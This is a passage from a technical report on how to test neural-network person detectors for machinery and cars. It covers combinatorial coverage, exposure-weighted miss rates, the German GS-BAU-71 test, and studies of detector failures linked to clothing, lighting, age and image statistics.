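Some of the researchers who established the software finding expect it to hold for networks too. In *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems*, a study with NIST, Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues (2021) hypothesize that a small number of basic changes to an image should be enough to trigger a network's errors. One reason to take this seriously is that the software curves look alike for databases, browsers and medical devices, which have little in common except that people wrote them. In all of them, failures that require many conditions at once are rare.

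Kuhn adds a practical reason. Developers of life-critical aircraft software have to show that their tests exercised the decisions in the code. Doing the same for a neural network shows very little, because the code stays the same whatever the network has learned. The network's behaviour depends on its weights and the input, so tests have to cover the input. Kuhn also gives examples of driving failures that people describe with few factors. In one with two factors, a camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. In another with three, sensors missed street signs and pedestrians because of rain, the angle of the car and the direction of the sun.

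Such descriptions are weak evidence because an investigator names the factors that stand out and has no reason to list ordinary ones, such as the truck's distance and shape. Those may have been just as necessary for the failure.

Kuhn also describes an experiment in which pairs of attributes seemed to matter to a learned model. Researchers trained one network on 21,151 satellite images from southern California and another on 10,849 from northern California to tell whether an image contained an aeroplane. They described each image by twelve features with three values each. The network trained on southern images did worse on northern ones, but the network trained on northern images did not do worse on southern ones. The southern images lacked 12 per cent of the pairs of values found in the northern images, while the northern images lacked only 2 per cent of the pairs found in the southern images.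 Missing pairs would explain why only the network trained on more images did worse on the other region, but this is one comparison between two regions, and combinations of three or more values could also have been missing.

Kuhn leaves open whether failures of autonomous systems also involve only one to six factors. He also notes that more testing and more users leave fewer failures with a single cause, because people find and fix those first. Retraining a detector on every miss found may likewise leave the misses that take more attributes. But the software evidence is mixed. Kuhn and colleagues were surprised to find that failures in medical devices already on sale were easier to trigger than those in the NASA system, which was still under development.

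### Tests on learned vision models

In *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019) found interactions between attributes in SqueezeDet, a small network used to detect cars and pedestrians. They tested it on four versions of a simulated street scene that differed only in the type of car, its colour and the colour of the pedestrian's trousers. With a blue car and blue trousers, the network detected both the car and the person. When both colours changed to white, it still detected the person but missed the car. With both still white but a different type of car, it detected the car and missed the person.

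Changing a nearby car made the detector miss a pedestrian whose own appearance had not changed. A tester who listed only the person's attributes would not have varied the car. Tuncali and colleagues conclude that errors come from combinations of attributes and that covering arrays suit this kind of network. But their example doesn't show how many attributes were needed to cause the miss. They show four of the eight possible combinations of two car types, two car colours and two trouser colours. Car colour and trouser colour change together in the comparisons they describe, so the miss may have depended on only one of them.

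In a larger experiment, a simulated pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The team covered all triples of the four attributes they thought most important, such as the speeds of the car and the pedestrian, and all pairs of the rest. This took 195 tests. In 65 of them, the perception system took too long to detect something that was visible, and 67 ended in a collision. An optimisation program then varied the settings of tests that the car had passed without a collision, which produced five more collisions. Covering combinations was a productive way to find failures, but the team did not work out how many attributes each failure required.

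Chandrasekaran and colleagues separated single changes from combined ones more carefully. They tested three networks that steer a car from camera images. For each of 19 road images, they tried 70 alterations, such as blurring, brightening or rotating the picture by a set amount. They kept only those that, applied alone, changed each network's steering by no more than 2.5 degrees, then combined them in pairwise test suites. For one image, 29 of 121 combined tests changed the steering of one network, Autumn, by more than 2.5 degrees, and 95 did so for another, Chauffeur. The third network passed every test for eight of the 19 images.

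Chandrasekaran and colleagues see this as initial support for their hypothesis. The result shows that changes that are harmless alone can cause an error together. But a pairwise suite sets every attribute in every test, so a single image could have as many as seven alterations. Seven changes of up to 2.5 degrees each could add up to 17.5 degrees, as the small losses of confidence do in the invented example, so the study does not show whether two alterations would have been enough.

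*Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) came closer to counting the attributes involved in an error. It studied classifiers, which assign a label to a whole picture. The researchers used an image generator to make pictures of minivans from descriptions with five attributes: viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background. They needed 1,230 of the 18,720 possible descriptions to cover every combination of values for any three attributes, and they made 16 pictures from each of the 1,230.

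One of the worst descriptions was a small orange minivan, seen from behind, in front of a snowy forest. When the team started with rear views of a plain minivan and changed one attribute at a time, the classifier still recognised a minivan. When they made all the changes together, it labelled 300 of 1,000 pictures as snowploughs. The researchers suggest that snowploughs are more often orange and photographed in snowy forests, and that a rear view hides the plough that would distinguish them from minivans.

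They then measured how much of the variation in the classifiers' confidence each group of attributes could explain. At least three attributes were needed to explain most of the confusion with snowploughs, while background and colour together explained a lot of the confusion with police vans. A pairwise suite might therefore find the police van error and miss the snowplough error, even though both involve the same list of attributes. The number of attributes needed may also differ between networks. One older network mistook a quarter of the orange minivans for snowploughs, while a newer one made that mistake with 1 per cent of the same pictures.

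Metzen and colleagues also tested classifiers on generated pictures of people, described by age, gender, region, hair and background. Most combinations caused no trouble, but for some, such as old African men with long hair, a classifier labelled up to a quarter of the pictures as apes. That description names four attributes, but the experiment does not show that all four were needed to cause the error. Generated pictures can differ from real ones, but the minivan error also occurred in real photographs. Of 16 that matched the orange minivan's description, the networks labelled between six and eight as snowploughs. These results show that learned vision models can fail on particular combinations of attributes, but a person detector has a different task, so they do not show how often person detectors fail this way.

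### Predicting combinations from pairs

None of these studies reports what share of a person detector's misses require one attribute, what share require two, and so on, so they offer no counterpart to the software percentages. To measure these shares, a tester would take each missed combination, set its attributes back to easy values one at a time, and find the smallest group that still causes the miss. Because a detector may miss some people with a given combination and not others, the tester would have to repeat this over many images.

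*TestifAI* predicts a model's accuracy under three or four simultaneous image alterations from tests with only one or two. If the alterations acted independently, the accuracies for each one could be multiplied. A model that stays correct on 90 per cent of images after scaling, 80 per cent after a contrast change and 70 per cent after blurring would be correct on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 per cent, after all three. Because alterations often influence each other, the tool instead predicts accuracy with a second model, trained on the results for single alterations and pairs.

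The researchers tested the method on five tasks, including object detection in 1,000 driving images with a recent network, YOLOv11. Four alterations with six levels each, counting "none" as a level, give 1,296 combinations, of which only 171 involve two alterations or fewer. Across the tasks, accuracy fell and varied more as the number of alterations rose, but the predictions for combinations of three or more had an overall error below 7 per cent. Where three alterations were all strong, the largest error was about 11 percentage points.

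Tests of pairs therefore provide much of the information needed to estimate roughly how a detector performs in difficult conditions, but they are little help with rare misses. The packing arm in the earlier example was allowed at most one miss in ten million encounters. If a prediction may be off by several percentage points, we cannot use it to distinguish a detector that meets this target from one that misses one person in a hundred. The paper also warns that predictions may fail when a model has higher-order effects that do not show up in single and paired tests, and a pairwise suite may overlook those interactions too.

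To check the predictions, the researchers tested the network on every image with every combination of alterations. These results could show how many alterations it takes to make the network fail on each image, but the paper reports average accuracy instead.

### What twenty tests leave out

Without such a count, a maker can still work out how many combinations a suite leaves untested. In the factory list, posture, orientation, clothing and lighting have 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 144 combinations. Each test covers one combination, so 20 tests leave at least 124 untested. If exactly one of the 144 makes the detector miss people and nobody knows which, 20 tests have at most a 14 per cent chance of including it.

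The same counting works for every group of attributes on the list:

| Attributes combined | Combinations of values | Most that 20 tests can reach | Fewest tests that could reach all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 166 | 166 (100%) | 16 |
| 3 | 732 | 400 (55%) | 48 |
| 4 | 1,809 | 300 (17%) | 144 |
| 5 | 2,376 | 120 (5%) | 432 |
| 6 | 1,296 | 20 (1.5%) | 1,296 |

Rendering all 1,296 cells would avoid the problem, but longer lists of attributes have too many combinations to render. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) describes a street scene with 16 attributes, most of them the types and colours of five cars. These have 31.25 billion combinations. The team covered all 2,562 pairs with 47 tests, which by the same counting reached at most 48 per cent of the triples. For any one car, its type,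 its colour and the colour of the pedestrian's trousers have 125 combinations, so the 47 tests missed at least 78 of them. A year later, the team varied these three attributes in the scene with the missed pedestrian.

Six was the highest number of interacting factors in the software studies. Covering every group of six attributes on that list would take at least 5⁶ = 15,625 tests. At 40 seconds each, the pace of the 195 simulated tests of 2019, they would take about a week on one computer. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that real suites can be two to three times the theoretical minimum, which would mean two or three weeks. A maker could run that many tests in simulation, but probably not by staging scenes with actors. Either way, the maker would be assuming that the limit of six found in ordinary software also applies to person detectors.

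## What does passing a coverage test say about the miss rate?

DGUV Test, the certification network of Germany's statutory accident insurers, has a standard test for camera systems that warn drivers of construction machines about people nearby. The rules are in its *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026), known as GS-BAU-71. The test varies position, posture, clothing and concealment, and a system passes only if it detects the test person and gives a warning in every trial.

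The machine stands still on flat ground, without heavy rain, dust, fog or smoke. The light may be between 50 and 80,000 lux, roughly from a dim corridor to full sun. The test person, who is between 1.50 and 1.90 metres tall, takes up at least 20 positions in full view and at least 10 more behind a pillar, a formwork board or similar cover that hides about a third of the body. At every position, the person appears once in a high-visibility vest and helmet and once without them.

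Three of the 20 open positions are close to the machine. There the person stands upright, first facing the camera, then side-on, then facing away. At the other 17, the tester draws two postures at random from six: standing or kneeling in each of those three orientations. Behind the cover, the person stands upright in all three orientations.

Thirty positions and two outfits make 60 trials. If each posture counts as a separate trial, there are 146. The tester also puts a cylinder up to a metre high in 10 positions, with and without a vest. The system must not report it as a person, so a detector that warns about everything would fail.

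The 60 trials are not random draws from real encounters. One test person could do them all in an afternoon, so they may share a build, a background and the weather. If the trials were random draws, 60 passes would show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below about 4.9 per cent. For 146 passes the figure would be 2.0 per cent.

A pass is still good evidence against large weaknesses. On the larger count, about 34 trials show a kneeling person. If the trials were independent, a detector that misses one kneeling person in ten would pass all of them only 3 per cent of the time, while one that misses one in a hundred would pass them all 71 per cent of the time.

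The required trials omit some pairs of values. Nobody has to kneel close to the machine or behind the cover, and nobody has to wear a helmet without a vest. The tester doesn't have to vary the light across the permitted range, although there are spot checks in artificial light. BG BAU's *Kamerabasierte Personenerkennungssysteme* (2024), a leaflet from the construction industry's insurer, makes testing under GS-BAU-71 a condition for subsidies. It describes camera-based detection systems as recognising people "in jeder Körperhaltung" (in every posture), but the 2026 test requires only standing and kneeling.

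The scheme includes no claim to an integrity level. GS-BAU-71 builds on DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing and certification of safety-related assistance systems on machinery* (2026), which treats a system that only warns the driver as a support and leaves full responsibility with the user. For a system of that kind, requirements such as a PL or SIL "do not have to be fulfilled". They do apply to a system that intervenes in the machine's motion as part of the maker's risk reduction. The 4.9 per cent limit is therefore not an objection to the scheme itself, but it would be an objection if a maker offered the same pass as evidence that a detector can stop a machine in time.

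### One pass per cell

Testing each cell only once makes sense in ordinary software testing because testers assume the result does not depend on which value they pick from a range. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) call this the uniformity hypothesis in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*. If a braking system treats all speeds from 0 to 5 km/h alike, a test at 3.1 km/h gives the same result as one at 4.9 km/h, so one passing test is enough for the whole range.

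A detector may find one person who is crouching in dim light and miss another. Wiesbrock and Großmann therefore restate the hypothesis for learned systems as the assumption that every sample in a cell has the same probability of failure. A detector that misses 95 per cent of the people in a cell would still pass a single trial one time in twenty, so one pass shows only that the cell's miss rate is at most 95 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

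To bound the miss rate in one cell at 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the tester needs 299 passes without a miss. For the 1,296 cells of the factory list, that makes 387,504 trials. These trials are not enough to trust all the bounds together, because if the miss rate in every cell were just over 1 per cent, about 65 cells would still show no misses by chance. To have 95 per cent confidence in all 1,296 bounds at once, the tester can divide the permitted 5 per cent of error equally among the cells. This raises the requirement to 1,012 passes per cell, or about 1.3 million trials. By comparison, 299 representative encounters without a miss would bound the overall miss rate at 1 per cent, but not the rate in any particular cell.

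If the uniformity hypothesis holds, the tester can use any 299 trials from a cell, but if it doesn't, the tester has to draw them in the same proportions as in real use. Otherwise an unlisted factor, like the sheet of plasterboard in the earlier example, may never appear in the trials, and 299 passes would not bound the cell's true miss rate.

The hypothesis also implies that testers can stop dividing a cell once they expect the same failure rate throughout it. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, concedes that testers can hardly do this systematically and advises making the model as fine as possible.

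There is some evidence that cells based on ordinary labels are not uniform. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) used a general image model to label people's attributes, such as whether they wore a hat. Among pictures that truly had the same attribute, the tested network's error rate sometimes differed between those the labelling model got right and those it got wrong. Blurred or half-hidden people may be hard for both models, which would explain the difference.

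### Attaching exposures to cells

To turn miss rates per cell into an overall rate, a maker also needs the exposures, but combinatorial testing does not supply them. As Cody and colleagues point out, combinatorial testing uses set theory where machine learning traditionally uses probability theory, so it records only whether a combination appears in the tests.

Wiesbrock illustrates the problem with a system that tells cats from dogs. It recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs, and its maker has promised a German customer 90 per cent overall. Two testers check this with 1,000 pictures each. One uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94 per cent. The other uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86 per cent. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the system's overall accuracy there is 90.7 per cent. Both testers would have found this figure if they had weighted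 their cat and dog results by that ratio.

A combinatorial tester would use about as many cats as dogs and measure 90 per cent. That is nearly right only because the two animals are almost equally common. In the earlier table of four cells, where exposures ranged from 1 to 80 per cent, the plain average was twenty times too high. The plain average can also be too low. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) divides the inputs of a simple classifier into 62,500 small cells. The plain average of their failure rates was 0.0030, but the average weighted by exposure was 0.0049, because the classifier failed more often in the more common cells.

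Wiesbrock proposes giving every cell an exposure by using a "probabilistically extended ontology". An ontology formally describes the things that can occur in an operating domain, with their properties and relations, and it divides the domain into cells much as an attribute list does. The extended version adds the probability of each cell. For example, if three in seven animals are dogs and one in three dogs is black, one picture in seven should show a black dog.

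Estimating thousands of such probabilities one by one is impractical, so the modeller states how common each value of each attribute is and how the attributes depend on one another. Some dependencies are strict (it snows only when it is cold), while others are tendencies (older children are usually taller). For tendencies, a "noise" parameter sets how closely one attribute follows the other, and the modeller can choose it to match a measured correlation. A program then calculates a probability for every combination, keeping the totals consistent with the stated frequency of each value.

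The dependencies can make a large difference to the overall miss rate. In the four-cell table, 13 per cent of people were crouching and 8 per cent of encounters took place in dim light. If posture and lighting are independent, about 1 per cent of encounters involve both, and the overall miss rate is 0.00013. Suppose instead that the only dark places on the site are maintenance pits, where everyone crouches. The shares of crouching people and dim light are the same, but the overall miss rate is 0.00081. If nobody crouches in dim light, the rate is 0.00003. So even with exact miss rates for all four cells, a maker who knows how common each value is, but not how often the values occur together, can calculate the overall rate only to within a factor of 28.

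Once the model is complete, a program draws test descriptions from it at random, so common situations appear often and rare ones seldom. Wiesbrock gives two formulas for the number of tests. To estimate a failure rate p to within a margin d, the tester needs

n ≥ (z/d)² × p,

where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. Measuring a rate of about 1 per cent to within 0.2 percentage points takes 9,604 tests. The other formula is for showing that the rate is below a limit p₀ when the maker expects it to be about half the limit, p = p₀/2:

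n ≥ (z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)².

Here z₁ depends on the accepted chance of rejecting a good detector and z₂ on the accepted chance of passing a bad one. If both chances are 5 per cent, both values are 1.645, and checking a limit of 1 per cent takes about 3,130 tests. This is about ten times the 299 needed when no misses are allowed, but the extra tests make the result fairer to the maker. A detector that misses 0.5 per cent of people is well within the limit, yet it would complete 299 tests without a miss only 22 per cent of the time.

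### Reweighting old results

A maker who already has combinatorial test results can weight them by exposure. The maker assigns each test to its cell and multiplies the result by the cell's exposure divided by the cell's share of the test set. The tester who used 100 dogs and 900 cats would count each dog 4.29 times and each cat 0.63 times, which changes the overall result from 94 per cent to 90.7 per cent.

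Reweighting changes the statistical significance of the results, so Wiesbrock warns that the tester has to recalculate it. In this example, 100 pictures of dogs now stand for three sevenths of all the animals, and the corrected figure is only as precise as one from about 335 random pictures.

The method also requires test data for every cell that occurs in use. A suite of sixteen pairwise tests leaves 1,280 of the 1,296 factory cells empty, and weighting cannot replace the missing results. The maker could merge cells until each contains a test, for instance by grouping the tests by posture alone. But crouching people differ in clothing, lighting and much else, so the uniformity hypothesis would be hard to defend for such a broad cell.

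### Combinatorial and representative test sets compared

Wiesbrock and Großmann report two experiments on how the choice of test set affects the measured result. In one, they tested an object detector on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They described the images by four kinds of content (people, vehicles, outdoor objects and accessories) and chose test sets that covered all pairs, all triples or all groups of four. They compared these test sets with random samples of the same size. As the coverage requirement became stricter, the test sets reflected the original data less well. They conclude that combinatorial testing "will never reproduce" the developer's quality figures.

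The other experiment used pedestrian images from the PETA data set, which are labelled with attributes such as age and clothing. The developer put the network's accuracy at about 0.955. When the researchers gave every combination of labels the same chance of selection, they measured a significantly different accuracy. Their result was closer to the developer's figure when they matched the selection to how common each label was, whether they took these frequencies from the data set or estimated them from public statistics and their own experience. It was closer still when they also modelled the dependencies between labels.

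In *On a Systematic Test of ML-Based Systems* (2024), Grube, Massah and colleagues, including Wiesbrock and Großmann, also compare the two ways of choosing tests. They conclude that the statistical properties of the test data significantly influence the results.

These experiments support the claim that a combinatorial sample can misstate accuracy, but they are weaker evidence that the proposed method measures accuracy correctly for a real site. Both use the developer's data as the standard of comparison, and in the pedestrian experiment the researchers took the test images from the training set. A sample that copies the proportions of a data set should reproduce the accuracy measured on that data set, even if the data set is nothing like the place where the detector will work. Proportions estimated from outside sources also came close, which is more impressive. The 2026 report applies the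 method to a simplified railway line and leaves for later both a thorough trial on a real AI system and a comparison with conventional methods.

### Averages that hide a group

Supporters of coverage testing can reply that a correct average miss rate may still hide a group of people whom the detector misses too often. In an example invented by Wiesbrock, a system is allowed to miss at most one in 100 million people on a railway track, a rate of 10⁻⁸. It misses light-skinned people at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ and dark-skinned people at 2 × 10⁻⁸. If the two groups are equally common, the average is 1.005 × 10⁻⁸, which Wiesbrock rounds to 10⁻⁸ and treats as meeting the requirement. Yet the system misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often as light-skinned people, and at twice the permitted rate.

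In their 2024 paper, Wiesbrock and Großmann suggested giving all skin colours equal shares of the test set in such cases. That would not help here, because the shares are already equal. The 2026 report instead requires the system to meet the limit in each group separately. Within each group, the tester draws the other attributes in the proportions in which they occur there. This means repeating a failure-rate test for every group someone has identified, with a full set of trials each time.

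An ordinary coverage test wouldn't reveal the difference in this example either. At a miss rate of two in 100 million, the detector would almost certainly pass a few staged trials with dark-skinned people. Coverage tests are much better at finding large weaknesses, and Gannamaneni and colleagues found one in a widely used image classifier. They gave it 202,599 portraits of celebrities and counted its answer as correct if the top label was "person". It was right for 94.4 per cent of all the pictures but wrong for 69 per cent of the 2,947 pictures of women wearing hats. The researchers suggest that it often treated the hat as the main object.

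Women in hats made up 1.5 per cent of the pictures but about 18 per cent of the errors. A random sample of 299 pictures would contain four or five of them, too few for their errors to stand out among the 17 or so in the sample. A tester who had listed hats and gender as attributes could have tried three pictures of women in hats, with a 97 per cent chance that the classifier would fail on at least one. Labelling a portrait with its most prominent object is a different task from finding people near a machine, so the 69 per cent error rate for women in hats can't be applied to detectors on building sites. The example does show that a classifier can have a low average error rate and still fail on most pictures with one combination of two attributes.

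Labelling errors can also hide a weak group. When the researchers used a general image model to identify women wearing hats, it selected 7,393 pictures. Many didn't belong in the group, so the measured error rate fell to 38 per cent. The researchers checked 60 labels for each attribute to estimate how often the labels were right, then used that estimate to correct the error rate to 61 per cent. The correction assumes that the labelling model and the tested model make mistakes independently, an assumption that did not always hold in the experiments.

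### Cells from one side, exposures from the other

Stratified testing combines a coverage tester's cells with exposures measured on site. The tester runs a chosen number of trials in each cell, calculates the cell's miss rate, and adds up the rates, weighted by exposure. Because of the weights, a rare cell can have far more than its natural share of trials without distorting the result.

For a fixed total number of trials, the most precise estimate comes from making the number in each cell proportional to e√(m(1 − m)), where e is the cell's exposure and m its miss rate. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. In the four-cell table, the crouching, dim cell accounts for 1 per cent of encounters but would receive 18 per cent of the trials. The tester would need less than a quarter as many trials as with random encounters to get an equally precise estimate. (Wiesbrock and Großmann recommend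 this allocation but print it without the square root, which would lose practically the whole saving in this example.)

The tester needs a preliminary round of tests to learn roughly where the misses are before choosing the allocation. If no misses occur, giving rare cells a larger share of a fixed number of trials can weaken the bound on the overall rate. After a clean run, that bound is about three times the largest ratio of exposure to number of trials in any cell, because all the detector's misses could be in the cell with the fewest trials relative to its exposure. With 1,000 trials divided equally among the four cells, the bound is 3 × 0.80/250, or 0.96 per cent. With the trials divided in proportion to exposure, it is 0.3 per cent, the same as for 1,000 random encounters.

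The same idea works without predefined cells if the maker has recordings from the site. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) presents DeepEST, a method that selects more of the inputs a network is likely to get wrong, then corrects for the uneven selection when estimating accuracy. For example, an input with twice the usual chance of selection would count half as much. *DeepSample* (2024) traces such methods to reliability testing of ordinary software, where researchers used unequal selection probabilities to make their estimates more efficient.

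Exposures are estimates too, and errors in them affect the overall rate. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments* shows how to include this uncertainty. If V stands for the variance of an estimate, each cell adds

m²V(e) + e²V(m) + V(e)V(m)

to the variance of the overall miss rate. Suppose a tester watches 1,000 encounters on site and sees 10 people crouching in dim light, then stages 1,000 trials in that cell and records 10 misses. The cell contributes 0.0001 to the overall miss rate, with a standard error of 0.000046. Running 10,000 staged trials instead would reduce the standard error only to about 0.000033, because the exposure would still rest on 10 people.

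The formula assumes that the estimates are independent. This is not quite true of exposures, which must add up to one, so overestimating one cell's exposure means underestimating others. An error also matters much more in some cells than in others. If 2 per cent of all encounters turn out to be crouching and bright instead of upright and bright, the overall miss rate in the table rises by only 1.4 per cent, but if they are crouching and dim, it rises to 2.6 times the original figure. Exposure therefore needs the most careful measurement in the cells where the detector misses people most often, and these are often too rare to count quickly. Exposures may also change from site to site, so a maker who sells the same detector to a second factory has to measure them again there, and can reuse the staged trials only if the miss rate within each cell stays the same.

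## Which factors behind missed people were not on the list?

Road crews and building workers wear reflective clothing so that drivers notice them in the dark. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which rates cars for safety, tested whether this clothing also helps cars that brake automatically for pedestrians. On two of the three cars tested, some of the clothing made automatic braking work less well.

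Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three small SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin crossing the road at night. The mannequin wore white clothes, black clothes, or black clothes with either a reflective running jacket or reflective strips at the joints and along the limbs. The light on the crossing averaged 0, 10 or 20 lux, and US highway authorities recommend 20. The mannequin started from either side of the road. With low-beam headlights, this made 24 combinations of clothing, light and starting side, and each car had up to three trials of each.

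The Subaru Forester hit the mannequin in 2 per cent of its trials, the Honda CR-V in 84 per cent and the Mazda CX-5 in 88 per cent. The CR-V did not slow down in any trial with the jacket or the strips. The CX-5 lost the following share of its speed on average, where anything below 100 per cent means that it hit the mannequin in at least some trials:

| Clothing | Unlit | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
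| Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Black with reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| White | about 34% | about 34% | about 34% |

The effect of clothing depended on the lighting, and finding this interaction took tests of the two together. The CX-5 slowed more for the jacket than for plain black on the unlit crossing, but less at 20 lux. With low beams on the unlit crossing, the CR-V did not slow for any of the four outfits, so a tester who compared clothes only there would have found no difference between them. At 10 or 20 lux, it slowed for black and white clothes but still not for the reflective ones.

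Reflective strips at the joints help human drivers because they make the movement of walking recognisable. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the cars may have registered separate segments instead of a body, but did not test this. They also had too few cars and trials for statistical tests.

A careful list would have included clothing, as the factory list in this report does. But according to AutoInformed's *High Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems*, the mannequins in IIHS's standard test wore only black shirts and blue trousers, and the CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating at night. Even a tester who varied clothing might have assumed that reflective material was easy to detect and that dark clothes needed the most trials.

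### High-visibility work clothing

Work clothing usually has its reflective strips on fluorescent fabric, which Kidd and Spivey left for later research. The American Automobile Association tested this in AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). Its mannequin crossed in front of four cars, in ordinary clothes or in the fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material that US road workers wear. The cars again drove at 40 km/h, and there was no street lighting at night. The table shows in how many of five runs each car avoided the mannequin:

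| Car | Day, ordinary | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| All (out of 20) | 18 | 19 | 12 | 13 |

The Accord neither warned the driver nor braked in any of its five night runs with high-visibility clothing. Pooling the four cars hides this, because the clothing then seems to make hardly any difference at night. If the runs were independent, we can be 95 per cent confident that the Accord fails more than 55 per cent of the time in this situation. It is less certain that the clothing made it worse. The Accord braked in three of the five runs with ordinary clothes, and a split of three to none would arise by chance about one time in twelve. The results for the CR-V, a car from the same manufacturer, make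 chance a less likely explanation.

On a building site, nearly everyone may be wearing a vest, so the exposure for this value of the clothing attribute can be close to one. GS-BAU-71, the German test for construction machines, includes the vest at every position. But it requires at least 50 lux, more than twice the light on the brightest crossing in the IIHS test, so a detector that misses people in reflective clothing only in the dark could pass.

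In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of automated cars for about thirty years, recalls a related failure in which an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its developers had apparently not trained it in rain or near roadworks, where people wear yellow. A list would have helped here before any test, because a developer who checked the training images for yellow raincoats and vests would have found none.

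### Age, gender and skin tone

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight widely studied pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four data sets. Two people labelled the pedestrians as male or female and as adult or child, and one data set already had labels for skin tone. The team used only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them. The per-frame miss rates, averaged over the eight detectors, were:

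| Group | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Light skin | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Dark skin | 27.2% | 44.0% |

All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults. The gap was 20 percentage points across day and night combined. The relative gap was largest for the most accurate detectors. Faster R-CNN, for example, missed 5 per cent of adults and 26 per cent of children. The gap has little effect on the average miss rate because only 591 of the 20,115 people with an age label were children. Leaving them out would lower the average from 24.3 to 23.8 per cent.

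Gender mattered mainly at night. By day, the average difference in miss rate between men and women was 0.1 percentage points, but at night six of the eight detectors missed women significantly more often than men. The average difference by skin tone was not significant by day or at night. All four general-purpose detectors missed light-skinned people more often overall, three of them significantly. These results do not support the title of an earlier version of the paper, from 2023, *Dark-skin individuals are at more risk on the street*.

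The Bosch team's 2020 list included "adult or child", so a tester using it would have looked for the largest gap, but it did not include gender or skin tone. These attributes may only be proxies for the real causes. Li and colleagues found that children and missed pedestrians both tend to take up less space in the image. If size is the cause, a factory without children has the same problem with workers who are kneeling or far away, and a tester who lists a person's height in pixels would find it. The paper does not explain the gap between men and women at night. If it comes from clothing or height, which it could, a tester who lists gender would find the weakness without learning what to fix.

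How much a factor matters also depends on the detector. MGAN, a pedestrian detector, missed 26 per cent of adults without rain and 53 per cent with it. YOLOX, a general-purpose detector, missed about 10 per cent without rain and 9 per cent with it. The data included only 277 rainy images, but a difference this large between two detectors is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Entropy and edges

People who draw up attribute lists name things they can see, such as posture or fog. But a network works with pixel values, and some statistical properties of those values predict misses even though nobody would mention them when describing a scene. In *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022) examined 21 possible factors, 17 from earlier research and four of their own. They trained six networks on rendered street scenes, also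 trained five of them on real scenes, and compared detection performance with the level of each factor.

A network can do badly on foggy images simply because few of them were in its training data, so the team accepted a factor as performance-limiting only if performance varied with it regardless of how often it occurred in that data. In *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors*, a thesis on the same work, Smajić (2022) accepted 16 of the 21 factors after inspecting graphs of these relationships. Occlusion, entropy, boundary edge strength and the shape of the box around the person had the most severe effects.

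Entropy measures how varied the pixels are inside the box that marks a person. If pᵢ is the share of pixels with brightness i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A box in a single shade of grey has an entropy of 0. Two equally common shades give 1 bit, and 256 equally common shades give 8 bits. The box around someone in plain overalls in front of a plain wall has low entropy, and so does the box around someone in thick fog.

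Boundary edge strength measures how clearly a person's outline stands out. A program calculates how sharply the brightness changes horizontally (dx) and vertically (dy) at each pixel, combines the two as √(dx² + dy²), and averages the result over a thin band along the outline. Bayzidi and colleagues give the example of a person in a black jacket in front of a dark building, for whom the value is low.

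The fourth factor is the height of the box divided by its width. It is an indirect measure of posture, because a standing person fills a tall, narrow box while someone bending or lying down fills a wider one. The camera's angle also changes this ratio. The ratio's link to missed people is evidence that unusual postures are hard for detectors, but it comes from streets, where few people crouch or lie down, and it doesn't show which postures cause the trouble.

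A safety engineer would probably list two of the rejected factors, lens flare and the overall brightness of the image. Another rejected factor, "contrast to background", compares how much the brightness varies within the person with how much it varies within the background. This differs from the similarly named contrast attribute on the Bosch list. A completely black figure in front of a completely white wall scores zero, although it is very easy to see. Rejecting this measure therefore doesn't mean that contrast in the everyday sense is unimportant.

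A tester cannot easily stage a person with a chosen entropy, but can calculate the entropy of every person in the existing images and look for ranges with few examples. This helps coverage because one measurement can reflect many causes. Dust, dusk and grey overalls in front of a grey wall all weaken a person's outline, so a test set with many weak outlines covers some of the effect of causes nobody listed, but not all of it. For example, reflective strips on black clothes add bright pixels to a dark figure, which probably raises its entropy, yet two cars did not brake for figures wearing them.

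### Searching the misses for a pattern

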